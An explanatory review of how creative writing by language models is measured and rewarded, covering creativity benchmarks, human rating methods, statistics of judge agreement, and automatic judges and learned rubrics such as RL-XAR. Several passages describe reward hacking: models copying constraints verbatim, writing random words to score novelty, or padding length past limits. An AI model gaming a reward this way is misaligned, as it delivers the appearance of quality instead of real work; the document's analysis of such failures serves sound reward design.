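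Lu and colleagues then tried to measure ideas instead of words. A language model picked out five core concepts from each text, and a program averaged the semantic distance between them. Human plots scored 0.447 and machine plots 0.421. The two kinds of solution scored the same, and rejected papers scored slightly higher than accepted ones.

### Separating quality, novelty and diversity

Creative quality is hard to measure partly because novelty can only be judged by comparison. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines eight tasks, from listing uses for objects to writing stories and code, and sorts seventeen measures into three groups. Quality is whether an output does its job, novelty is how far it departs from ordinary answers, and diversity is how much the model's answers differ from one another.

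Across 17 models, the quality measures tended to correlate with one another, as did the diversity measures, but the novelty measures often didn't. For example, the correlation was −0.25 between a measure of surprising transitions between a story's sentences and a measure of whether a coding solution differed from known human ones. A developer who wants to reward novelty therefore has to specify what the output is compared with, which for haiku might be published haiku or the model's own usual output. Diversity raises a different difficulty because it is a property of a set of outputs rather than of a single poem.

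CreativityPrism also reports an overall score, the average of the three, so a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another, which Kim and Runco object to. Mistral-7B scored 0.268 for quality, 0.393 for novelty and 0.607 for diversity, an average of 0.423. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.374, 0.398 and 0.445, an average of 0.406, so it ranks lower despite much better quality. A geometric mean reverses the order, giving Mistral 0.400 and Qwen 0.405. Hou and colleagues offer the average only as a convenience and advise developers to choose the dimensions that suit their purpose.

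### Adding constraints until the story breaks

A model might score well on a broad request by retelling a good story from its training data. *CS4* (Atmakuru, Nainani and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this by making the request more specific. Each prompt has 7, 15, 23, 31 or 39 constraints, mostly about plot and style, and an existing story is less likely to fit as the number grows. The models revise a basic story written by GPT-4 to meet the constraints.

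A model's score at n constraints is the coherence of its stories, from 0 to 1, multiplied by the share of constraints they meet. GPT-3.5 judged both. Atmakuru and colleagues also subtract the score at 39 constraints from the score at 7, and treat a smaller drop as a sign of creativity.

| Model | Score at 7 constraints | Score at 39 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B Instruct | 0.630 | 0.477 | 0.153 |
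| OLMo-7B Base | 0.380 | 0.199 | 0.181 |
| OLMo-7B SFT | 0.546 | 0.326 | 0.220 |
| OLMo-7B Instruct | 0.710 | 0.370 | 0.340 |

OLMo Instruct is the SFT model after further training on human preferences. That training helped a lot with 7 constraints but much less with 39. Even the small gain at 39 may come from length, since the Instruct model's median story was 843 words despite a 500-word limit.

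The drop would make a bad reward because a model could improve its score by writing worse stories for the easy prompts. OLMo Base has the second-smallest drop in the table because its stories were already poor with 7 constraints. The product is a safer reward, but Atmakuru and colleagues noticed that models could copy plot constraints into the story almost word for word. Such copying satisfies the constraints but sacrifices coherence, much as the flower-shop answer did with its required words.

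### From evaluation to reward

An evaluation can work well on stories whose writers were not trying to raise the score. But training reinforces whatever scores highest, so the easiest way to get a high score matters as much as the evaluation's average accuracy.

| Measure | What it scores | Agreement with people | Cost per output | Cheapest way to score well without merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torrance writing test, with experts | Fourteen features of a story | 0.41 per question, 0.69 for totals | About $60 for three readers | Copy a good story that the readers don't know |
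| Same test, with a judge model and a reference story | The same features, compared with the reference | Same order as experts for 75% of pairs | 28 comparisons by a model | Copy the reference, since a tie counts as a pass |
| CreativityPrism | A model's quality, novelty and diversity | Its judge models passed a test against human raters, mostly computer scientists | Varies by task; five of eight need a judge model | Make up for poor quality with variety |
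| CS4 | Coherence and constraints met | High for constraints in early checks; no human ratings of story quality | Up to 39 verdicts and a comparison | Copy the constraints into the story |
| Count of different words (*CLIN*) | Elaboration | 0.67 | Almost nothing | List different words |
| N-gram novelty | Unusual wording | About 9% of judgments on the most novel phrases were "creative" | A search of a text collection | Write random words |
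| Semantic distance | Spread of meanings | Little or no separation in Lu and colleagues' tests | One vector per word or concept | Pick random nouns from a dictionary |
| Perplexity | Unpredictability | Wrong direction in two of Lu and colleagues' three tests | One pass through a language model | Write random words |

Experts are the hardest to fool, but having them score every rollout would cost too much. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid experts $80 to read and judge four stories, which took two hours or more. A training run like Pyatkin and colleagues', with 60,000 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, produces 960,000 outputs. At $20 per story, paying one expert to judge each output would cost $19.2 million.

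Measures that take little compute need a safeguard against nonsense, and Modarres and colleagues propose a check meant to prevent this kind of reward hacking. A program deletes or shuffles a few words in a text and compares the perplexity of the damaged versions with that of the original. The damage makes a sensible sentence much less predictable but has little effect on a string of random words. When the researchers shuffled half the words in their Persian texts, the average quality score fell from 0.85 to 0.61. They have not tried the check in training, and it would not catch fluent clichés.

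N-gram novelty can still be useful as a minimum requirement. A program could reject any haiku that shares a long run of words with a published one, to catch poems copied from an anthology. Once a poem passed, stranger wording would earn no extra reward, so the model would have no incentive to write nonsense such as "tractor cheese maybe".

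## How should people judge creative work?

A program can reject a haiku copied from an anthology or filled with random words. Choosing the better of two original, readable haiku still takes a reader, and readers can disagree.

### The Consensual Assessment Technique

Psychologists often judge creative work with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. It collects separate opinions from people who know the field and checks whether they agree. Amabile argued that these people share a sense of what is creative in their field, so the technique doesn't need a definition of creativity. *A scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019) sets out the usual guidelines, which would apply to haiku as follows.

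1. Collect poems written for the same task.
2. Recruit judges who know poetry, at least at the level of the poems in the set.
3. Have each judge work alone, without training, discussion or a definition of creativity.
4. Give each judge the poems in a different random order.
5. Ask for ratings relative to the other poems in the set, and not to the great haiku of the past.
6. The first time, also ask about technical skill and aesthetic appeal, to see whether the judges can separate these from creativity.
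7. Check that the judges agree well enough, then average their ratings.

Relative scoring suits GRPO, which also compares each rollout only with others for the same prompt. But relative scores from separate sessions can't be compared. Even if training improved every poem, a panel that saw only the new ones would still spread its scores from worst to best, with about the same average as before. To compare a model before and after training, researchers have to mix poems from both versions in one pool.

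The common advice is to use five to ten judges, but Cseh and Jeffries found studies with anywhere from 2 to 134, and rating scales with three to ten points. In one data set, each judge apparently scored more than 3,500 answers. Cseh and Jeffries know of no study that has tested how many works a judge can compare at a time.

### Ten poets and 106 students

*A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the judges need to be experts. In the study, 205 college students had ten minutes to write a haiku-like poem about science fiction, with three lines and fewer than 17 syllables. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6.

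The researchers measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates how reliable a panel's average rating is. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. The poets scored 0.83 and the students 0.94, so the students look more consistent. But alpha rises with the size of the panel, because individual quirks average out. If one judge has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of k judges:

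k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The two alphas imply an r of about 0.33 for a poet and 0.12 for a student. Ten students would have an alpha of only 0.58, and it would take about 37 to match the ten poets.

Even the full panel of students was measuring something different from what the poets measured. The two groups' average ratings had a correlation of only 0.22, and noise can't explain why it was so low. If both panels were perfectly consistent, the correlation would still be only about 0.24, as estimated by dividing 0.22 by the square root of the product of the two alphas. Recruiting more students would therefore not have brought their average ratings much closer to the poets'.

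The students also gave higher ratings, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. The instructions asked for roughly equal numbers of poems at each of the six levels, which would give an average of 3.5, so the students can't have followed them closely. The paper also lists 6.88 as the highest average student rating, on a scale that stops at 6, so the student data probably contains an error.

Experts and novices agreed more closely on short stories. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, report a correlation of 0.71 between the two groups' ratings, although the ratings of ten novices had a reliability of only 0.53. People with some training are a promising compromise. Cseh and Jeffries describe one study in which gifted young writers judged poems and stories much as experts did, and another in which people with intermediate knowledge could replace experts as judges of writing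 but not of product design.

Kaufman and Baer argue that when experts and novices disagree about creativity, the experts' opinion should prevail, because a field's experts define what counts as creative in it. But they also say the People's Choice Awards may predict which films will make money better than critics do. Similarly, a model that writes greeting card verses should please the people who buy the cards, whatever poets think of the verses. A developer therefore has to decide whose opinion to reward before worrying about how accurately to measure it.

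### When the choice of reader reverses the result

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors. The MFA writers and 516 college graduates recruited online then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, and chose the better-written one without knowing which was which. The MFA writers never judged their own work.

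| Readers | Chose the AI passage, prompted models | Chose the AI passage, fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | 27% | 58% |
| College graduates | 57% | 70% |

With prompted models, a developer who asked the writers would conclude that the AI was much worse than people, and one who asked the graduates would conclude that it was slightly better. (The percentages for prompted models come from converting the paper's odds ratios, which look more dramatic. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the odds that the AI wins. A ratio of 5.42 means odds of about 2.3 to 1, or 70%.)

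The way researchers combine votes also changes the figure. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that the majority vote of three experts favored the human passage in 82.7% of cases in the same experiment, although individual experts chose it only about 73% of the time. If three people each independently choose the human passage with probability 0.735, the majority will choose it about 83% of the time.

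The readers' written explanations suggest why the groups differed. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow, clarity and emotional effect, while experts discussed narrative voice, the characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Experts also tended to reject passages that an AI detector flagged, partly because of their clichés, which bothered lay readers much less. Fine-tuning removed most of the clichés. The models are now old, but the difference in what readers look for doesn't depend on the model.

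Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, went further and compared AI poems with famous ones. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for poems in the style of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and used the first ones it produced. In one experiment, 1,634 people guessed whether each poem was by a human or by AI, and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second, 696 people rated five AI poems and five human ones on a seven-point scale. The AI poems averaged about one point higher for overall quality, and each scored higher than every human poem.

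Few of these readers knew much about poetry. In the first experiment, about 90% said they read it a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest that the readers found the AI poems easier to understand and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed the AI poems' quality in a reply titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Davis and the readers could both be right, since a poem can be banal and still please people who seldom read poetry. The second experiment used only five poems from each source, so its results are better evidence about those ten poems than about AI poetry in general.

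The closest thing to a replication of Porter and Machery's study in 2026 used better-trained readers. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) spent seven months coaching GPT-4 in Hebrew poetry, then mixed its poems with work by established poets. Fifty humanities students and graduates labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human. Unlike Porter and Machery's readers, they were not clearly more likely to label a poem as human when AI had written it. They judged only who wrote each poem and did not rate its quality.

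### Reading low agreement

For choices between categories, a common measure of agreement is kappa, which subtracts the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the test with prompted models, kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among the MFA writers and 0.08 among the college graduates. Suppose two readers agree when they both choose the human passage or both choose the AI one. The writers chose the human passage about 73.5% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance about 61% of the time (0.735² + 0.265² ≈ 0.61). A kappa of 0.41 then means they agreed about 77% of the time. By the same calculation, two graduates agreed about 55% of the time, against 51% by chance.

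Kappa can be low because readers are careless or guessing, or because they have stable tastes that differ. To tell which, researchers can show readers some of the same pairs again a few weeks later. The disagreement is mostly noise if readers contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, and mostly taste if they repeat their choices.

Noise is easier to handle than differences in taste, because averaging more readers' judgments reduces it. Even with a kappa of 0.08, the graduates' overall preference for AI passages was clear across thousands of judgments. But averaging different tastes can produce a score that reflects nobody's taste. If half the readers love rhymed poems and half love free verse, the average is a tie, and a reward based on it doesn't train the model to write either kind well. Training for one group at a time, or telling the model which reader it is writing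 for, would preserve these different preferences.

### Four ways to ask

The form of the question affects both the cost and what a developer can learn.

| Format | What the judge does | Agreement | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores each work, for example from 1 to 6 | Reliability of 0.33 for one poet, 0.83 for ten | One reading per work |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two works | Kappa of 0.41 for MFA writers, 0.08 for graduates | Two readings per choice, or $7.50 for an MFA writer |
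| Best-worst choice | Picks the best and the worst of four works | No figure from these studies | Four readings for five comparisons |
| Yes-or-no test | Answers set questions about one work | Kappa of 0.41 per question in the Torrance writing test | About $20 per story for fourteen questions |

The agreement figures don't show which format is best, because the works and judges differed between formats and reliability is on a different scale from kappa.

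Ratings are easy to collect, but people use scales differently, as the generous students did. A pairwise choice avoids this problem, but it doesn't show whether a win was narrow or whether both poems were bad. Large groups also require many comparisons, since 16 rollouts make 120 possible pairs.

Best-worst choices get more information from each reading. If a judge picks A as the best of four haiku and D as the worst, we know that A beats B, C and D, and that B and C beat D. Two decisions settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown. This works well for haiku but would be much harder with four long stories, because the judge has to remember all of them.

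Yes-or-no tests show a developer what is wrong, such as a weak ending or a cliché. But a story can pass every test and still be dull, so an overall judgment is also worth collecting.

### Hiding who wrote it

People rate the same work lower when they believe that AI made it. Porter and Machery told some readers that every poem was by a human and others that every poem was by AI. The second group's average rating for overall quality was 0.81 points lower, a difference nearly as large as the AI poems' advantage. In *Lit bots beware*, University of Michigan researchers describe a similar penalty for creative writing by ChatGPT. They tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human, and presenting the work as a collaboration, but none of these reliably reduced the penalty.

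Readers still guess who made a work when the labels are removed. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the ratings of the 230 people whom Porter and Machery had told nothing about who wrote the poems. For each extra point people gave a poem, they were 11.5 percentage points more likely to say a human had written it. Chen and colleagues also analysed an online quiz in which thousands of people judged 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite, and the link was similar for AI and human pictures.

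People may infer a human author because they like the work, or they may like it more because they suspect a human author. Chen and colleagues can't separate the two explanations with these data. If the second is even partly right, a blinded panel will still mark down work that looks machine-made. People can prefer work they find less human-like, though. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged one set of AI answers less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. Asking both questions on the same screen may have influenced the answers, so it is safer to ask about authorship only after all the quality judgments are in.

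For a model trained on form checks, the important comparison is between its work and the reference model's. Judges can know that both are AI, but not which version wrote which poem. If one version has a noticeable habit, such as using only short words, judges may learn to recognise it after a few pairs. Dividing the pairs among many judges helps, because each judge sees fewer of them.

Length can also bias judges, who may take a longer piece for a more thorough one. Chakrabarty and colleagues held both writers and models to the length of the original author's passage, and Tohar and colleagues matched their poems for length. The pieces being compared may also differ in form, not just authorship. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), a test of Czech poetry, a language model continued a free-verse poem in rhyme.

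Researchers should match the length of the two models' outputs by giving both models the same target and checking it with a program. Discarding pairs of unequal length afterward could hide the damage they are looking for. If training had taught a model to answer in one word, as with "config", those answers would be among the first discarded.

### Upvotes

Votes on websites cost almost nothing to collect and come from people who chose to read the work. LitBench, a benchmark for automatic judges of stories, uses these votes. But a vote count depends on how many people saw the post as well as on its quality. Suppose 1,000 people see one poem and 5% upvote it, while 200 people see another and 10% upvote it. The first gets 50 votes and the second gets 20, although readers of the second were twice as likely to vote for it.

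Dividing by the number of views would fix that example, but it wouldn't remove the effects of a famous author, a popular subject or an early vote that encourages others. Voters aren't blinded and seldom check the form, so a funny limerick with a broken metre may get many upvotes. Popularity can also fail to reflect the quality a developer cares about, as it did with counter-intuitiveness in the Lichess puzzles. Upvotes are useful for collecting many examples of work a community likes, but developers should use a smaller blinded test to check what the votes measure.

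### How many comparisons are enough?

Suppose judges really do prefer the trained model's poems, but only 55% of the time. Telling this from an even split takes a surprisingly large test. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the preference, the number of comparisons is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 780

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. A 60% preference would need only about 195 comparisons, because the formula divides by the square of the gap from 50%, and that gap is twice as large.

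Tohar and colleagues had 150 judgments of human poems. Their 95% confidence interval for the share labelled human runs from about 46% to 62%, so the result is consistent with both pure guessing and a modest ability to recognise human work.

The formula assumes independent comparisons. Choices by the same judge aren't independent, since someone who dislikes archaic words will keep voting against a model that uses them. If each judge makes m comparisons, and ρ is the correlation between two choices by the same judge, the required number grows by a factor of

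1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 comparisons per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the test needs about 1,520 comparisons from 76 judges. At the $7.50 per comparison that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid MFA writers, it would cost $11,400, which is affordable for a final test.

Adding comparisons can't make up for having too few judges. With the same correlation of 0.05, ten judges can never provide more information than 200 independent comparisons, however many they make. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), which describes a system that writes scripts for short dramas, had five readers, two of them co-authors, judge the same 45 pairs. At that correlation, their 225 judgments would be worth about 70 independent ones, or fewer once we allow for the repeated pairs. The paper acknowledges that its margins of error apply only to those five readers.

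Repeated prompts cause the same problem. If a thousand judges compare two poems about a heron, their votes can show precisely which poem people prefer, but little about which model writes better poems. Using a new prompt for each comparison is therefore better where possible.

Training a reward model takes even more labels. For *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters labelled more than 4,000 pairs of stories for training and another 500 for testing.

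### A protocol for poems with a checkable form

To find out whether training on form has helped or harmed a model's poems, a developer could proceed as follows.

1. Before training, set aside some prompts and some judges. Use neither for the reward, nor for training any model that supplies it.
2. After training, give the set-aside prompts to both the trained model and the reference model. Run the form check on every output and record each model's pass rate.
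3. For each prompt, pick one passing poem from each model at random. If the reference model seldom passes, keep sampling up to a fixed limit, and report how many prompts had to be left out.
4. Show each pair to the set-aside judges in random order, without saying which model wrote which poem. Tell them what form the prompt required and that both poems meet it, then ask which is the better answer to the request.
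5. Show each judge a few pairs twice, some time apart, to separate noise from taste.
6. Report the pass rates and the judges' preferences separately, with the level of agreement and margins of error that allow for repeated judges and prompts.

Programs count syllables better than people do, so checking form first saves the judges that work. The judges also need to know about the constraint, because they might otherwise mark a poem down for obeying it, as with the tiramisu recipe.

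Combining form and quality into one score would hide what a model needs to improve. Suppose one model passes the form check 95% of the time and judges call 25% of its passing poems good, while another passes 40% of the time and judges call 60% of its passing poems good. Both produce a good, correct poem in about 24% of attempts. The first model needs to write better poems, but the second may only need a filter that discards poems that fail the form check.

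The set-aside judges test whether the trained model's work appeals to people other than those whose choices shaped its reward. If it wins with those people but loses with everyone else, the model has learned what those particular people like.

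## Can an automatic judge recognise good creative writing?

People can't read every output of a training run, so developers use an automatic judge, a model that scores or compares works. The judge can be an ordinary language model that answers a prompt such as "Which of these stories is better?", or a reward model trained on human preferences to give a numerical score.

The simplest test of a judge is whether it agrees with people about the quality of existing writing. A judge must pass this test to be useful as a reward, but it may still fail once a model trains against it.

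### Learning from pairs

Most reward models learn from pairs of works in which people preferred one to the other. The usual method relies on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every work gets a score r, and the chance that a reader prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a reward model gives one haiku 1.2 and another 0.2. The scores differ by 1, so the formula predicts that a reader will choose the first 73% of the time. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the reader's choice. This is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the reader chose the first haiku and −log 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the reader chose the second. The gradient on the scores is 2.7 times as large in the second case. Over many readers, training adjusts the scores until the predictions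 match how often readers choose each haiku. If three readers in four choose the first, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 3 ≈ 1.1.

Adding 5 to every score changes none of these probabilities, which is harmless in GRPO because it subtracts the group's average. The formula makes a stronger assumption that all works lie on one scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 88% of the time, even if readers' actual preferences differ.

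### Agreement with Reddit voters

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) trained judges on pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and others vote on them. It treated the story with more votes in each pair as the better one. To make votes a more reliable measure, it kept only stories with at least ten votes, required a gap of at least 25%, and required the winner to be the later post, so that it had less time to collect votes. The longer story still won 65% of these pairs, so a judge could have scored 65% by always picking the longer story. *LitBench* therefore dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

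This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. Guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Language model trained to answer "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Language model trained to explain first, then answer | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
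| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |

After training, a small model that had done little better than guessing judged creative writing better than any of the large models tested. Those large models date from early 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's best models.

Because votes are noisy, even an ideal judge would score below 100%. Suppose, for illustration, that the story with more votes is the one most readers would prefer in 85% of pairs. A judge that picks the story most readers would prefer 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the votes, would then score 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%.

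But a judge could also reach 78% by learning the tastes of one forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that the winners often had a twist or a clever joke. In a simple model they fitted to predict the votes, a protagonist's detailed inner thoughts counted most in a story's favour, and sustained first-person narration counted most against it. Penalising first-person narration may be right for a developer whose readers are on r/WritingPrompts, but it's a strange rule for fiction in general.

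The judge did not transfer well. Fein and colleagues tested their best model on five other sets of writing comparisons, many of them between edited drafts or machine-written texts. It scored 67% on one set and between 47% and 54%, near chance, on the other four, which included stories from the Torrance writing test.

They also tested the judge on new machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories per prompt for 40 prompts, the judge picked the best and worst for each, and 46 online workers compared the two without seeing the scores. The workers chose the story the judge had scored higher 56.4% of the time. This is better than chance, but the best and worst of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart. GRPO needs a judge that can rank ordinary rollouts from one model, where the differences are smaller.

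Part of the problem may be that readers disagree with each other. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, two college graduates agreed only about 55% of the time. If readers split in the same proportion on every pair of texts, that rate implies that about 66% of them chose the more popular text in each pair. Even a judge that always picked the more popular text would then match a single one of these readers only about 66% of the time.

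### Should a judge explain itself?

The drop from 78% to 72% is surprising because reasoning before an answer helps models with mathematics. The model that explained first was trained to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1, whose choices matched the voters' only 70% of the time. It may have learned GPT-4.1's judgements along with its explanations.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports contrary results. On its test, WritingPreferenceBench, reward models that only output a score were right 52.7% of the time, while those that reasoned first were right 81.8% of the time. The test's labels are quite different from upvotes. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), eleven professional evaluators first spent eight hours practising with a shared rubric. A pair counted only if at least two of three evaluators agreed and the scores differed by at least a point on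 a scale from 0 to 3. Such judgments may be easier for a model that reasons through criteria to reproduce than the votes of people who were simply enjoying a story. Discarding disputed pairs also makes the test easier.

Average accuracy can also hide large differences between genres. Individual models in *Beyond Correctness* ranged from 18.2% to 92%, so a developer who wants to reward haiku should test the judge on poems.

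Because a judge has only two verdicts to choose from, it can pick the right one and still explain it poorly. Training on verdicts alone then reinforces the poor explanation. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,000 human-written critiques to train a second model that lists the points a good critique should make. The judge earned extra reward for covering those points, but only when its verdict was right. On general assistant answers, this reduced the share of correct verdicts that came with unreliable critiques from 26% to 17%. On LitBench, the judge reached 69.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for training on verdicts alone. Both figures are below Fein and colleagues' 78%, probably because LitBench stories were only part of a training set that also covered code, mathematics and safety.

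### Judges that prefer machine prose

All the stories in LitBench are by people, so it doesn't test whether a judge can tell expert writing from fluent machine prose. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta tested this with academic papers. They removed one section from a paper, such as the abstract or conclusion, and had GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement of about the same length. The same two models acted as judges. When the prompt only asked which version was better, they chose the machine-written section over the original in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first version can't explain the result.

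Rubrics made the judging worse. The researchers had GPT-5.6 write instructions for producing a rubric, a list of criteria, for each missing section. With these rubrics, the judges scored the machine-written section higher every time. The criteria tended to list claims, methods and results from the rest of the paper, and the models' sections covered them all, whereas the human writers had left much of that material out on purpose.

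Other studies have found the same leaning. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first, but an automatic judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2490 for GPT-5.2. On the usual chess Elo scale, that gap predicts about one human win in 280,000 comparisons.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, asked people and a judge model to rate 100 stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 by five language models, without saying who wrote them. For creativity, people gave the human stories an average of 3.16 out of 5 and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every AI story a 5. GRPO learns from differences in reward between outputs for the same prompt, so it would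 learn nothing from a judge that gave them all the same score.

The judge's scores for the human stories did vary, but they matched people's ratings poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity ratings were most closely linked to elaboration, whereas people's were more strongly linked to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise.

### Learning a rubric from expert writing

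To address this, the Meta researchers derived the rubric from expert writing. They call the method RL-XAR, for reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics. It needs no new human ratings because it treats the original section as the better one in every pair. For papers, the rubric-learning loop works as follows.

1. A model reads the paper without the missing section, along with a "meta-prompt" that tells it how to write a rubric. It produces four to six criteria, with weights that add up to 1.
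2. A judge scores the expert's section and a machine-written one on each criterion, from 0 to 10. A program takes the weighted average and lowers it if the section is much too long or too short.
3. The program subtracts the machine-written section's score from the expert's. The average of these gaps is the score for the meta-prompt.
4. Another model sees the meta-prompt, the average gap and the judge's comments on each pair, with the worst failures first. It rewrites the meta-prompt to widen the gap, with an instruction to do so "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".
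5. The loop repeats, and the researchers keep the best meta-prompt.

They ran seven iterations on 32 sections from eight papers, then tested the results on 20 sections from five held-out papers. Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the competing sections and the rubrics and did the scoring, while Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, rewrote the meta-prompt. On the held-out papers, the average gap rose from −4.2 to +2.76, mainly because the machine-written sections' scores fell.

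The best meta-prompt gives the most weight, 35% to 40%, to keeping each section to its own purpose. It rewards leaving things out, and a single detail that belongs in another section limits the score on that criterion to 5. This corrects the "miniature paper" problem but can go too far. The meta-prompt rules out methods and exact results in abstracts, so the abstract of *LitBench* would lose marks for giving the figures 73% and 78%, which many readers would look for.

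The judge applying the rubric also has to be strong enough. This table shows the average gap between the judge's scores for expert writing and for Muse Spark's, using rubrics that Kimi K2.6 developed. A positive number means the expert writing scored higher.

| Task | GPT-5.6 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Qwen3.8 | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | +1.65 | +2.76 | +1.95 | +2.15 |
| Story continuations | +4.52 | +2.77 | +2.22 | −0.80 |
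| Wikipedia sections | +2.64 | +1.07 | +1.10 | −1.16 |

The smallest judge preferred the machine-written text for stories and Wikipedia articles, even with the learned criteria. For papers, its gap was as large as the other judges', perhaps because a stray result in an abstract is easier to spot than a flat scene in a novel.

Letting the rubric writer see the expert's section widens the gap further, from 1.79 to 2.49 on held-out papers with GPT-5.6 as the judge. But the rubric may then partly reward resemblance to that one text, and every prompt needs an expert answer. The *New Yorker* comparison in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models* can fail to rank candidates that are all far worse than the reference, because they can all get the lowest mark.

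### Training on the learned rubrics

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt and the much larger Qwen3.8 as the judge. For the final scores, they switched the judge to GPT-5.6 and scaled the results so that expert writing scores 10.

| Task | Before | After | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Story continuations | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
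| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

The paper task used 2,244 sections and three successive sets of rubrics, each aimed at the faults that remained in the current model. After training on the first set, the model scored 11.0 on it, better than the experts, but only 7.0 on the second set, down from 10.4 before training. Training on both sets brought the second score back to 10.4. On the third set, which the researchers used only for testing, the final model scored 9.6, up from 8.4 for the untrained model. The table reports each model's lowest score across the three sets.

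For stories, the model read about 2,500 words of a novel by a Nobel laureate or an early Pulitzer winner and wrote the next 300. Stories had only one round of rubrics, so the judge that gave the score of 8.2 used the same rubrics the model trained on, though it was not the judge used in training. The gain on Wikipedia articles was small. Li and colleagues suspect that either the model or the training judge was too weak. A weak training judge would fit the judge comparison, where the gap measured by Qwen3.8 on this task was less than half the gap measured by GPT-5.6.

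The study's authors also compared the trained and untrained models' work themselves, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's work 16 to 2 on paper sections and 19 to 1 on stories. The paper sections came from their own papers, so they were experts on the content, but they also knew what the rubrics were meant to reward. The main faults they reported in the untrained model's sections were weak focus and a tendency to write a "mini-paper", both of which the rubrics targeted.

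The scores of 16 to 2 and 19 to 1 are too lopsided to be luck, so the training produced writing that these readers liked better. But no human readers compared the trained model's writing with the expert originals or with writing by Claude or GPT-5.6. The only evidence that it beats those models is its rubric scores.

### Quality or authorship?

RL-XAR assumes that the expert's text is better than the model's in every pair. This is plausible for prize-winning novelists and a 27-billion-parameter model, but less so for stronger models or ordinary writers. Tutone and colleagues' readers saw no clear difference in creativity between amateur stories and AI ones. The MFA writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment preferred fine-tuned models' passages to their peers' more than half the time. If the model's text is sometimes better, the loop will revise the rubric until it penalises the qualities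 that made that text better.

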